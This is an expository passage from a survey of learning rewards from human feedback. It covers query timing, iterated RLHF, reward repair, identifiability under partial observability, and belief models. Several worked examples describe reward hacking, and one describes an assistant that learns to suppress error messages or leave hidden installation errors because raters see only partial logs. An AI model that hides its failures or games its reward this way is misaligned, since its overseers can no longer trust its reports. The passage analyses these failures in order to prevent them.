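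| Route | Score from the reward model | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line over the laptop | −16 | −16 |
| Short detour past the elbow | −2 | −10 |
| Long detour | −4 | −4 |

Training leads the robot to the short detour, the one route that the model gets wrong. If the robot asks the person to compare the two detours, the model (with $\beta = 1$) gives the answer "long detour" a probability of 12%, but the person will give that answer 99.8% of the time. The robot will switch to the long detour once the learned penalty for each step near the elbow exceeds 0.5, because the short detour has four such steps and a lead of 2 points. The robot can therefore choose the right route even if the learned penalty is still well below 2.

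The weight for the elbow would have stayed at zero however many more questions the agent asked about the old clips, because none of those clips shows a person at the table.

A policy finds overrated behaviour even when the model is right on average. If 100 routes are equally good and the model's scores are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of one point, the score of a route picked at random is off by about 0.8 points on average, in either direction. The route with the highest score is overrated by about 2.5 points on average, because a large error in its favour put it at the top.

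Errors in the other direction are harder to find. If the model wrongly assumed that the person minded coffee near their elbow, the robot would take the long detour and lose 2 points on every trip. Unless it occasionally tried the short detour, it would have no clip of that route to show, so nobody would correct the model. The repair also requires that the person can see what is wrong with the clip, and that the reward model has a feature that can express the correction.

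### Asking throughout training

Christiano and colleagues tested the effect of timing by comparing a version of their method that asked questions throughout training with one that asked only at the start. Both received the same number of answers, 700 for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game, and these came from the tasks' real reward functions, not from people. The standard schedule asked many questions early and fewer later, with the rate halving each time the length of training doubled. Asking only at the start gave poor results, which Christiano and colleagues attribute to the change in the policy's behaviour. A model fitted to early clips captures only part of the true reward, and maximising that part produced odd behaviour such as the endless rallies on Pong.

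Their random questions also benefited from this schedule, which helps explain why selecting clips by disagreement added so little. A random clip of the current policy already shows what the reward model has led it to do. *LEMUR* (2026) repeated the comparison with a similar design. Its learner picked the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than it needed, which gave a modest gain over random pairs. The amount of behaviour in each clip mattered much more. Christiano and colleagues had also found that the model learned more per question from longer clips, though less per frame.

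Developers of language models repeat the same loop, each time collecting preferences between new pairs of responses from the updated policy. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists Claude and Llama among the systems built this way, and notes that the pairs usually come from the policy's ordinary randomness rather than a search for informative ones.

#### How much the rounds repair

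In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds on a small language model with 410 million parameters. A much larger "gold" reward model replaced the human raters, so the researchers could compare the learned score with the true one. In each round, they collected preferences on the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions.

In the first round, training far enough from the starting model made the true score collapse below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even after equally heavy training. Fitting the reward model to all the answers so far worked best, but using only the latest 1,000 also prevented the collapse. The improvement therefore came partly from asking about new behaviour, not just from having more data. However, the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some exploitation of the reward model remained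 after four in every variant.

When each round continued from the previous policy, runs that had badly exploited an earlier reward model failed to recover even with a better one, partly because their responses had lost variety. Restarting every round from the model as it was before RLHF was more reliable, although it discards what the policy had learned.

Rounds can also be much shorter. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four schedules on a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters:

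- Offline: collect all the comparisons on responses from the starting model.
- Periodic: retrain the reward model and policy after every 25,600 comparisons, and sample new responses from the result.
- Online: adjust both after every 64 comparisons.
- Online with selection: also use the reward model's uncertainty to choose which responses to compare.

With selection, the online method needed fewer than 20,000 answers to match the offline method with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project that a million answers would match a billion offline ones, an extrapolation far beyond their data. Frequent questions alone were not enough, since earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

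Online questions did far better here than the mixed findings on selection alone would suggest. The experiment is strong evidence that a model can learn a rater's preferences from fewer answers. However, the same simulated rater, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered the questions and judged the final model, so the experiment could not detect a policy that had learned to exploit the rater's mistakes.

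### What to compare the behaviour with

In most of these experiments, both items in a comparison come from the same policy, so they may share a fault. If both clips show the coffee robot brushing past someone's elbow, the model learns little about avoiding elbows, whichever clip the person prefers. Comparing either clip with one in which the robot does the task differently can be more useful.

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) present a method that starts from a hand-written reward function and compares the resulting policy with a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. They tested it on four simulated tasks in which the hand-written reward is known to be faulty.

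| Task | Fault in the written reward | What the trained policy does |
|---|---|---|
| Steering automated cars on a motorway | Rewards average speed | Blocks the on-ramp so that other cars can't merge |
| Setting lockdown rules in a pandemic | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict rules when infections are low |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money |
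| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | Counts dry tomatoes as watered when the agent visits a sprinkler | Never waters all the tomatoes |

The method keeps the written reward and learns a correction $g$ that it adds to it:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. If the person prefers the long detour to the short one, the learner could fit $g$ by raising the score of the long detour or by lowering that of the short one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering, because most known cases of reward hacking (scoring well on a reward while missing its purpose) come from rewards that score some behaviour too highly. Their training objective therefore penalizes any correction to the preferred trajectory. It also penalizes corrections wherever the written reward already ranks two trajectories as the person does. Both penalties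 fade over time in case these assumptions are wrong.

The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy in all four tasks. After two rounds of questions, the method did much better than every alternative in three tasks and matched the best one in the motorway task. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and another method for correcting the written reward, which asked about the most uncertain pairs from its own policy. Even a randomly initialised reference policy gave a useful contrast. Simulated raters who saw whole trajectories supplied all the answers, and the results are averages over three runs.

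Under stricter assumptions, the researchers also prove that the repaired policy is at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing. The person must compare every trajectory of one policy with every trajectory of the other, make no mistakes, and judge each trajectory by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. Roughly, if the reference policy were still better, the answers would favour it, the reward would be refitted to match them, and training on that reward would have changed the repaired policy. The proof guarantees only that the repaired policy is as good as the reference, which is a weak result if the reference is mediocre.

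### Asking the designer to choose a reward

A policy's behaviour can look perfect during training even though the reward is wrong. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is tuning the reward of an agent that books flights. She would pay $5 extra to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. When she penalizes only price, the agent picks a $6 flight with a stopover. She adds a penalty for stopovers, and it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted. She thinks she is finished, but overnight flights still carry no penalty, and on the next trip the agent books one.

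Showing Alice the agent's current choice would not reveal the problem, because the $7 flight is the best one available. The method instead asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One leads to the $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She would not choose either flight for herself, but her preference for the $8 one shows that she minds flying overnight.

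The human model assumes that the designer judges a reward function by the behaviour it produces in the training environment:

$$P(\text{designer picks } w) \;\propto\; \exp\bigl(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[G^*(\xi_w)]\bigr)$$

Here $\xi_w$ is the behaviour of an agent that optimises reward function $w$, and $G^*$ is the true return. The system updates its belief about the true reward after each answer and picks the next question by information gain. It can ask the designer to choose among a few complete reward functions, or it can fix most of the weights and ask the designer to set the rest, perhaps with sliders.

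Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on choices among 100 flights and on navigation in a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. They measured the reward lost in 100 new environments. In one test, repeatedly choosing from small, random sets of reward functions began to outperform a single choice from the full range after as few as five questions. A choice from the full range shows which reward works best in training, but it never makes the designer compare two flawed options. Selecting the questions by information gain improved the results further, especially in later questions, when little uncertainty remained and a random question was unlikely to reduce it.

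The method can also learn a complicated reward from questions about simple ones. In one experiment, the true reward contained interactions between features, while every reward function in the questions was a weighted sum of features. When the learner wrongly assumed that the true reward was also a weighted sum, it became confident but did badly in new environments.

No real designers tested the method, and they might find it hard to judge a reward function by its consequences. The questions also depend on what the training environment contains. If none of the available flights were overnight, no choice between reward functions could show that Alice dislikes overnight flights.

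### Asking about imagined behaviour

An agent that can ask only about what it has done must spill coffee before it can learn that spilling is bad. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoid this with a method called ReQueST, which asks about trajectories that the agent has only imagined. The agent first learns a model of how the world responds to its actions. It then constructs query trajectories for four purposes:

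- to maximise the disagreement among several reward models, so that the answer is likely to change them;
- to maximise predicted reward, which exposes behaviour that the reward model overrates;
- to minimise predicted reward, which gives the model examples of unsafe behaviour;
- to differ as much as possible from the trajectories that the person has already labelled.

The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. To keep the scenes intelligible, ReQueST balances the purpose of the query, $J(\tau)$, against the probability $p(\tau)$ that the world model gives to trajectory $\tau$:

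$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_\tau \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

A large $\lambda$ produces realistic scenes, and a small one allows stranger but possibly more informative ones.

In the navigation task, an agent has to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It starts far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with a version of Christiano and colleagues' method, whose questions were about the current policy's behaviour in the training environment. That policy had little reason to go near the trap, so the reward model never learned about the trap, and the agent failed 75% of the time in the test. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

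In the same task, ReQueST corrected the reward model before the agent took any real action. After training on the first demonstrations, the model predicted even higher reward for moving past the goal in the same direction. ReQueST's reward-maximising queries therefore showed hypothetical states with the agent in the far corner. The simulated user labelled those positions neutral, and later queries of this type clustered inside the goal.

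The second test was a car-racing video game in which the agent sees only images. ReQueST again did better than asking about actual driving, which seldom showed the car leaving the road. Removing the queries that minimise predicted reward hurt performance most here, because they supplied those rare unsafe examples. Realism also mattered more than in navigation, where ReQueST needed to be able to generate positions that the agent couldn't reach in one step. In car racing, it did best when every generated scene followed the world model.

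Reddy and colleagues used simulated users and needed a world model. For navigation, they wrote its rules by hand. For car racing, the agent learned it from random driving. On a real road, that driving would itself be dangerous. But a world model can serve many later tasks, so the agent might have to take those risks only once, or it could learn from records of past accidents.

### Questions that do not help the current policy

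In the navigation task, ReQueST lost its advantage over questions about real behaviour when the agent started the test in the same place as in training, far from the trap. It then did about as well or worse. A question about a trap that the agent will never meet improves the reward model without improving what the agent does. But in car racing, ReQueST did better even though the training and test environments were the same, because questions about actual driving covered too little of what could happen on the track.

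Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that this problem is common even without imagined behaviour. Many robotics methods store everything the agent has done in a large buffer, reuse it for training and draw their queries from it, so a clip may come from a much earlier policy. In a simple task where an agent crosses a square to a goal, the reward models typically disagreed most about clips of places that the current policy no longer visited. Answers about these clips could improve the reward model overall without guiding the agent's next steps.

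The remedy has two main parts. The system picks queries at random from only the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. It also draws half of the policy's training experience from those trajectories, so the policy learns most where the reward model has recent answers. With the same number of answers, this method did better on all six simulated locomotion tasks and on three robot-arm tasks than two established methods, which train three reward models and select queries on which the models disagree. It needed only one reward model. Drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole buffer of stored trajectories made the results worse.

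*STAIR* (2025) refines this advice, finding a similar mismatch within single questions about tasks with several stages. People tended to prefer clips that started later in the task. If the coffee robot is still learning to grasp the mug, comparing a grasp with a successful delivery will mostly show that people prefer deliveries. Learning was faster when both clips came from the same stage.

The current policy may also be the wrong thing to ask about. A robot that knows only three routes, all of which spill coffee, can learn which spill is mildest, but it needs to know about routes without spills. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) uses a bound on lost performance to show that labels should ideally reduce uncertainty about the states the truly best policy would visit. Nobody knows those states in advance, so its method looks for uncertain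 states from which the agent can reach others that currently look valuable. *OPRIDE* (2026) also chooses questions for what they reveal about the best policy rather than the whole reward function. Both methods use fixed collections of past behaviour, which contain no recent trajectories from a current policy.

So the best question depends on how the reward will be used. Questions about recent behaviour often suit an agent that will keep doing the same job in the same place. If the agent will move somewhere new, it needs answers about situations that its current policy never reaches.

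### Training a fresh policy on the repaired reward

Hu and colleagues noticed that their learned reward could differ from the true reward and still guide the current policy better. In some tasks, the policy learned faster from the learned reward than from the true one. But a reward that fits one policy so closely may not work for another.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, froze a learned reward and trained a new policy on it from scratch to test whether the reward captured what people want. If it did, the new policy should do about as well as the one that had trained alongside the reward. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the new policy often did much worse.

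The researchers varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of questions but kept the number of questions the same. Longer training, up to 8 million steps in total instead of 1 million, improved the original policies but made the new ones worse. The researchers suspect that the comparisons came to show mostly good running, which left the reward model with few examples of the steps from bad running to good that a new policy has to learn first. Drawing queries only from recent behaviour could have the same effect, because the answers would again mostly cover what the current policy does. But the evidence is limited to simple tasks, and longer training had no such effect in McKinney and colleagues' small grid worlds.

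Another cause of failure appeared in a grid world with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the reward model had little data on the outer room and sometimes gave parts of it a high score by accident. The original policies did not exploit these errors, but a new policy, optimised afresh, could go straight to the highest-scoring place. With a single reward model, nearly as many new policies did substantially worse than the originals as did better. When the scores of five models were averaged, every new policy did at least as well as its original, because averaging shrinks accidental errors. In the earlier example of 100 equally good routes, averaging five models with independent errors would reduce the overrating of the top route from 2.5 points to about 1.1.

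More recent results are better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that training new policies on their repaired rewards worked reliably across different random starts. Comparing the policy with a reference throughout may help, because the data then always include a second kind of behaviour. The language-model experiments of Wolf and colleagues also suggest that repaired rewards can be used for retraining, since restarting the policy in every round is a form of retraining. However, each restart began from a model whose responses were already in the data.

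Even a reward that passes this test can fail under more optimisation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained policies on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair. Performance held up or improved in the motorway and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. Without further questions, there was no way to correct the reward for any new behaviour the policy found.

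## When the answers determine the true reward

Asking more questions can correct the reward for behaviour that a policy has only just discovered, but some errors remain no matter how many questions people answer. Whether an error remains depends largely on what people can see when they answer.

### When the person sees everything

Suppose a person sees both trajectories in full and answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The learner can then solve the formula for the difference in return:

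$$G_1 - G_2 = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Here $P$ is the share of answers that favour the first trajectory. By comparing every trajectory with the same reference trajectory, the learner can recover the whole return function except for a constant, which comparisons cannot determine. The constant does not affect which policy is best, so unlimited comparisons also determine the best policy.

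If $\beta$ is unknown, the learner can't recover the scale of the returns. The scale doesn't affect which policy is best, but it would matter to an agent that has to weigh a gain in return against a fixed penalty for asking.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what can be learned about a reward function from unlimited data of many kinds. The test is whether all the reward functions that would have produced the same data lead to the same result in the intended use. If they do, the learner can safely pick any of them.

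#### Different rewards with the same returns

Comparisons of complete trajectories often leave the reward function itself undetermined. Suppose the coffee robot's learned reward adds a point for every step towards the person and subtracts a point for every step away. If all trips start at the kettle and end at the person, every route has the same total bonus, however much it winds. Comparing complete trips therefore could not reveal the bonus, but the bonus would also never change the robot's choice of route.

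This kind of change to a reward function is called potential shaping. Each state $s$ gets a number $\Phi(s)$, and the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ changes by $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ (with a discount factor on the first term if later rewards count for less). When these changes are added up along a trajectory, the intermediate terms cancel. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward function except for potential shaping that shifts all returns equally and the rewards for steps the agent can never take.

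If people also compare clips of any length, down to a single step, the answers determine the reward for every possible step. But this assumes that people judge only the reward within the clip, which Marklund and Van Roy doubted in their chess example.

An undetermined reward for steps the robot cannot reach is harmless until someone moves the robot to a place where it can reach them. Skalse and colleagues point out that the learned reward for those steps depends mostly on how the learning algorithm happens to generalise.

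Demonstrations also may not reveal how much a person values each possible outcome of an action. Suppose sliding the mug across the table ends half the time in a clean delivery, worth 4 points, and half the time in a spill, worth −2. A person deciding whether to slide the mug cares only about the average, which is 1, so they would make the same choices if the spill were worth 4 and the clean delivery −2. On a less slippery table, where 10% of slides end in a spill, the true rewards give an average of 3.4 and the swapped ones give −1.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward can depend on how an action turns out, demonstrations put almost no limit on the reward in a new setting where actions have different chances of success. Asking the person to compare a clip of a clean delivery with a clip of a spill would tell the two rewards apart.

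#### What a person's mistakes reveal

A person who never makes mistakes reveals less about the true reward than one whose mistakes follow the formula. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, doing nothing is worth 0 and a visible failure is worth −4. An attempt with a 50% chance of success is worth 1, so the assistant should try. If a failure were worth −10, the attempt would be worth −2 and the assistant should leave the system alone. A person who never makes mistakes would compare any two of these outcomes the same way in both cases, because their order is the same. Someone who answers by the formula with $\beta = 1$ would wrongly prefer the failure to doing nothing about once in 56 comparisons in the first case and once in 22,000 in the second.

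Skalse and colleagues warn that this extra information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Asking about gambles is a safer way to get it. For example, the assistant could ask whether the person would rather have it do nothing or try an installation with a 50% chance of success. With enough questions like this, even a perfectly reliable person's answers determine the returns up to an added constant and a scale factor.

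Real learners also get a limited number of answers, and large gaps take many answers to measure. With $\beta = 1$, an agent can measure a gap of 2 points with a standard error of about 0.3 from 100 answers. Measuring a gap of 10 points with a standard error of 0.7 takes about 46,000. But if the agent can find intermediate trajectories spaced 2 points apart, it can ask 100 times about each of the five smaller gaps and measure the full gap just as precisely with 500 answers. Choosing the right questions can therefore greatly reduce the number of answers needed, even when random questions would eventually reveal the same thing.

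### When the person sees only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues also asked how much a learner could find out if it knew the belief matrix $B$, which contains the probabilities a person assigns to the trajectories that could have produced each log. The learner can then solve the choice formula for the apparent values $B \cdot G$, up to a constant. Any other return function with the same apparent values would have produced the same answers.

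Their theorem says exactly which return functions these are. A return function $\tilde G$ fits all the answers if and only if

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \,\cap\, \operatorname{im}\Gamma$$

where $c$ is a constant. The change $G'$ has to satisfy two conditions:

- It is in $\ker B$, the kernel of $B$. This means that for every log, the increases and decreases in return cancel out when the person averages over what might have happened.
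- It is in $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$, the set of return functions that some reward function can produce. Returns are sums of rewards over states, so if two trajectories pass through the same state, a change in that state's reward affects both.

Lang and colleagues call the set of all such changes the *ambiguity*. Unlike potential shaping, which changes how a return is divided among the steps, these changes alter the returns themselves, so they can change which policy is best.

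#### Three installations

In one example of how this can go wrong, an assistant's run ends in one of three ways. Whenever the log shows an installation, the person thinks the two kinds of installation are equally likely.

| What happened | Log | True return | Another return function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean installation | "Installed" | 6 | −4 |
| Installation with a hidden error | "Installed" | −4 | 6 |
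| Nothing | Empty | 0 | 0 |

With one row per log and one column per outcome, the belief matrix is

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The "Installed" log appears to be worth $\tfrac12 \times 6 - \tfrac12 \times 4 = 1$ under the true returns, and also 1 under the other return function. At $\beta = 1$, the person prefers it to the empty log 73% of the time in either case. More answers would estimate this rate more precisely, but even a million would show only that the returns of the two kinds of installation add up to 2. If the learner happened to settle on the other return function, it would train the assistant to leave hidden errors on purpose.

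The two return functions differ by $(-10, 10, 0)$, and the person's averaging cancels this difference. The second condition doesn't help here because each outcome can have its own reward, so any combination of returns is possible.

In this example, ordinary RLHF would learn the returns $(1, 1, 0)$, which also fit the answers, and would neither favor nor avoid hidden errors. Knowing the person's beliefs can therefore make the result worse if the learner picks badly among the return functions that fit. Lang and colleagues give a case of this in which two actions look the same and are equally bad, and a third is better. Ordinary RLHF gets this right because the average of two equal returns is the same as each of them. A learner that takes the person's beliefs into account may instead assign a very high return to one of the bad actions and a very low one to the other.

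#### A question that adds a row

The theorem implies that the assistant can remove the ambiguity with a question that reveals which case the person is judging, such as "Would you rather have an installation with a hidden error or no installation at all?" The person no longer averages over two possibilities, so the question adds the row $(0, 1, 0)$ to $B$. At $\beta = 1$, the person chooses the hidden error 1.8% of the time, which shows that its return is 4 below that of doing nothing. Since the returns of the two kinds of installation add up to 2, the clean one must be worth 6.

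A question can be useful even if it leaves some doubt. Suppose the assistant shows a warning that makes the person 80% sure of a hidden error. The installation then appears worth $0.2 \times 6 - 0.8 \times 4 = -2$, and the learner can combine this with the earlier value of 1 to recover both returns. But a weak hint requires much more precise data. If the warning raised the person's suspicion only from 50% to 55%, an error of 0.1 in the apparent value would cause a 2-point error in the estimated gap between a clean installation and one with a hidden error. With the stronger warning, the same error would shift the estimate by only a third of a point.

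Noisy observations can be harmless for the same reason. Lang and colleagues consider two actions with returns −1 and 2 and a person who correctly identifies the action two-thirds of the time. The two observations therefore appear to be worth 0 and 1, and a learner that knows the error rate can calculate the true returns from these values, even if it doesn't know which observation the person received each time. In the installation example, by contrast, the original log never contains any evidence that would change the person's 50% estimate.

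### Questions about values and questions about facts

The person can say how bad a hidden error would be, but not whether the latest installation contains one. That is a question of fact, and perhaps only the assistant knows the answer. If the assistant asked "did it work?", the person could only guess from the log.

Learning the true return function requires answers about values, and these answers can concern imaginary cases. A user can judge a hidden error without ever having experienced one. In the model of Lang and colleagues, the learner sees complete trajectories, so once it knows the return of a hidden error, it can penalize every such error, including those the user will never notice.

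In practice, a record of every command doesn't guarantee that the reward model will recognise an error in it. Lang and colleagues suggest that people could question the agent about the facts that matter to them. They compare this to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it has worked out about the world. Doing so would require finding out what the model believes and translating that into concepts people use, and they describe the problem as unsolved. They also suggest mixing quick judgements based on partial information with more laborious ones based on full information. For instance, an engineer could test a sample of the installations before judging them. This would add the missing row without relying on the assistant's own account.

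Some questions about values also need a new answer each time. An email assistant that has learned how much a user minds a leaked contract still has to find out which Alex they mean today. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if a fixed share of tasks is ambiguous even given everything said so far, an agent that never asks before acting makes mistakes in proportion to the number of such tasks. If it can ask $k$ questions with $m$ possible answers each, and every question divides the remaining possibilities evenly, the bound on its mistakes in those tasks shrinks in proportion to $m^{-k}$. For example, two questions with four possible answers each would cut the bound to a sixteenth.

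### The two installation examples

Lang and colleagues applied their theorem to the CUDA and NumPy examples and reached opposite verdicts.

The CUDA example is ambiguous even for a learner that knows $B$, partly because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Both kinds of success have a true return of 11. If the user thinks they are equally likely, returns of 1 for a success with visible errors and 21 for a success with suppressed errors would lead to the same answers as the true returns. With a 50% chance of success, suppressing errors would then seem to return 8 on average and showing them −1.5, so the assistant would learn to hide its failures. Even a clear opinion from the user about failures doesn't resolve this, because the ambiguity is about successes.

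The NumPy example has no ambiguity, although stopping after Python and quietly installing NumPy leave the same log. Other logs provide the missing information:

1. Comparing a failed NumPy installation without Python to doing nothing shows that a failure subtracts 1 point.
2. Installing Python and then visibly failing to install NumPy has a return of 0, so Python alone must be worth 1.
3. If the user is 90% sure that a silent log means success, that log appears to be worth 5.5. Since $0.9 \times 6 + 0.1 \times 1 = 5.5$, the quiet installation must be worth 6.

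This works because returns are sums of rewards, so a failed NumPy installation subtracts the same amount with or without Python. If the user minded that failure more after Python had worked, the second step would give the wrong answer.

In another example, timing resolves the ambiguity. An agent enters one of two hidden states that look the same but tend to last for different lengths of time. After a short wait, the person thinks one state is more likely, and after a longer wait, they think both are equally likely. Their judgements of short and long waits therefore reflect differently weighted averages of the two states' rewards, which is enough to work out each reward. However, this requires the person to know the agent's policy and reason perfectly about the delay.

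#### Testing the theory

To test whether knowing $B$ helps, Lang and colleagues fitted reward functions to the exact choice probabilities of a simulated user. One learner assumed, as in ordinary RLHF, that the user saw everything, while the other had the correct $B$. They repeated each test ten times, and each test produced the same policy every time.

| Example | Chance of success | How the user reads a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | Learner with the correct $B$ |
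|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Tries, hides errors | Tries, hides errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries, shows errors | Stops (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Stops | Tries quietly (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Tries with a verbose log | Tries quietly (best) |

The theory guarantees only two of the three best policies in the last column, the ones for NumPy. In the second CUDA case, other return functions also fit the answers, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck.

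The best policies didn't look good to the user. In the second CUDA case, the user underestimated the assistant by an average of 5.4 points, because stopping looked like a hidden failure. A company that judged its assistant by satisfaction scores might conclude that the correct method had made the assistant worse.

#### When the assumed beliefs are slightly wrong

Nobody can know $B$ exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in $B$ lead to small errors in the return function:

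$$\lVert \tilde G - G \rVert \;\le\; \rho\,\lVert G \rVert\, Q$$

Here $\rho$ is the size of the error in $B$, which must be small enough for the proof to apply. The factor $Q$ depends only on the true $B$ and on which return functions are possible, and is large when very different returns would lead to nearly the same answers. The error in any policy's expected return is no larger than this bound, so a policy trained on $\tilde G$ falls short of the best one by at most twice the bound.

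Direct questions also help protect the learner against its own mistakes about what people believe. In the three-installation example, suppose the assistant has asked about the hidden error, and the learner assumes that the person considers both kinds of installation equally likely. If the person is actually 60% sure of a clean one, the "Installed" log appears to be worth 2, and the learner concludes that a clean installation is worth 8 instead of 6. An error of 0.1 in the assumed belief thus causes an error of 2 points in the estimated return. Suppose instead that the assistant has given only the weak hint, which the learner thinks raises the person's suspicion to 55%. If the hint actually raises it to 53%, the learner estimates returns of 4 and −2 instead of 6 and −4, so an error of just 0.02 shifts both estimates by 2 points.

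*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) traces a similar chain of errors that starts instead with an inexact model of how the world changes. The inexact model leads to wrong beliefs about the hidden state, then to a wrong description of each trajectory's features, and then to errors in the learned reward. The analysis assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

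### Beliefs about features

For a real software agent, $B$ would need to include, for every possible log, a probability for each sequence of events that could have produced it. People don't form such detailed beliefs, and nobody could write them down. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program is simple or has a security hole.

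Let $\lambda(\xi)$ list how strongly each feature is present in trajectory $\xi$, and let $\epsilon(o)$ list how strongly a person believes each feature to be present after seeing $o$. With weights $w$ for how much the person likes each feature,

$$G(\xi) = \lambda(\xi)^\top w, \qquad \text{rating}(o) = \epsilon(o)^\top w$$

The learner knows $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ and has to work out $w$ from the ratings. Lang and Forré call such a belief model *complete* if any two sets of weights that produce the same ratings also produce the same returns. This holds if the features of every trajectory are a weighted combination of the features that the person believed were in the things they rated.

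Their simplest example is a child, Alice, who scores four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 together show that the weight is 2 for non-linear storytelling and −1 for moral lessons. The other two stories then give 1 for scariness and −2 for rule-breaking. These four scores are enough to predict how Alice would score any story, as long as these are the only features she cares about. Prior knowledge can replace some of the data. If the learner knew that a child's weights for scariness and moral lessons are always exact opposites, it wouldn't need story 3.

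In a second example, a reviewer rates four programs and misses a security hole in one of them. The reviewer believes that none of the programs has a security hole, so the learner can't tell from the ratings how much the reviewer minds security holes. Even a return function that rewards them fits the ratings perfectly. Adding a fifth program with a hole that the reviewer notices solves the problem, because the learner can then penalize security holes everywhere, including in the program where the reviewer missed one. The fifth program has the same effect as the question about hidden errors in the installation example.

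This is much easier than making sure reviewers never miss anything. They only need to notice each kind of problem sometimes, in cases that let the learner separate it from the others. But the learner must know which problems they noticed. If it wrongly assumed that the reviewer had seen the security hole in the earlier program, it would take the good rating as evidence that the reviewer doesn't mind such holes.

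#### Using a model that covers the true one

Since nobody has a list of all the features people care about, Lang and Forré relax the requirement that the learner know the true belief model. They say one belief model *covers* another if it can reproduce every combination of returns and ratings that the other allows. They prove that a learner can find the true return function with any complete model that covers the true belief model.

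The two requirements conflict because a richer model is more likely to cover the true one but is at least as ambiguous. In one example, a person looks from below at a robot hand and a button in a two-by-two grid, so they can't tell whether the hand is in the upper or lower row. The person doesn't care about the orientation of the scene. A model that distinguishes every position covers the person's simpler one, and it is complete if the learner assumes that mirrored or rotated scenes have equal rewards. Without that assumption, it still covers the true one, but a reward function could favour pressing in one position and penalize pressing in its mirror image, and these effects would cancel out in every rating.

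#### Building the belief model from a language model

Lang and Forré propose using the internal activations of a large AI model as the features. Other researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to directions in these activations, so a weighted sum of activations might be able to represent what people care about. The procedure would have three steps:

1. Feed the model what the person saw, and record its activations as a stand-in for $\epsilon(o)$.
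2. Find the weights on the activations that best predict the person's ratings.
3. Feed the model the complete trajectory, apply the same weights to its new activations, and use the result as the return for training the policy.

In the first step, the model ought to miss whatever the person misses. If the person lacks information but would understand it, hiding the same information from the model may be enough. The method is then ordinary RLHF, except that while learning from the ratings, the reward model receives only what the person saw. If the person would also overlook visible flaws, Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training.

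They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and report no experiments. A model told to think like a person might change what it writes without changing its activations. Some evidence supports this concern, since researchers can sometimes tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true even when the model's output is false. Comparisons also give a weaker guarantee than the numerical ratings in the theory, because they leave a constant undetermined. With raw activations, the weights that absorb this constant may raise some returns more than others.

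Even if all of this worked, the person would still have to see the right examples. If no user had ever rated a case in which they believed the assistant had hidden an error, the second step would have no data on how much people mind hidden errors. The third step could then detect a hidden error in the full record and still give it the wrong value. An agent that can choose its questions could look for features of its own trajectories that no person has knowingly judged, and ask about those.

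## When the model of the human is wrong

A learner that uses Bayes' rule can find the true reward only if that reward is among its candidates. Otherwise, the learner usually grows more and more confident in one of the wrong candidates.

### How answers build false confidence

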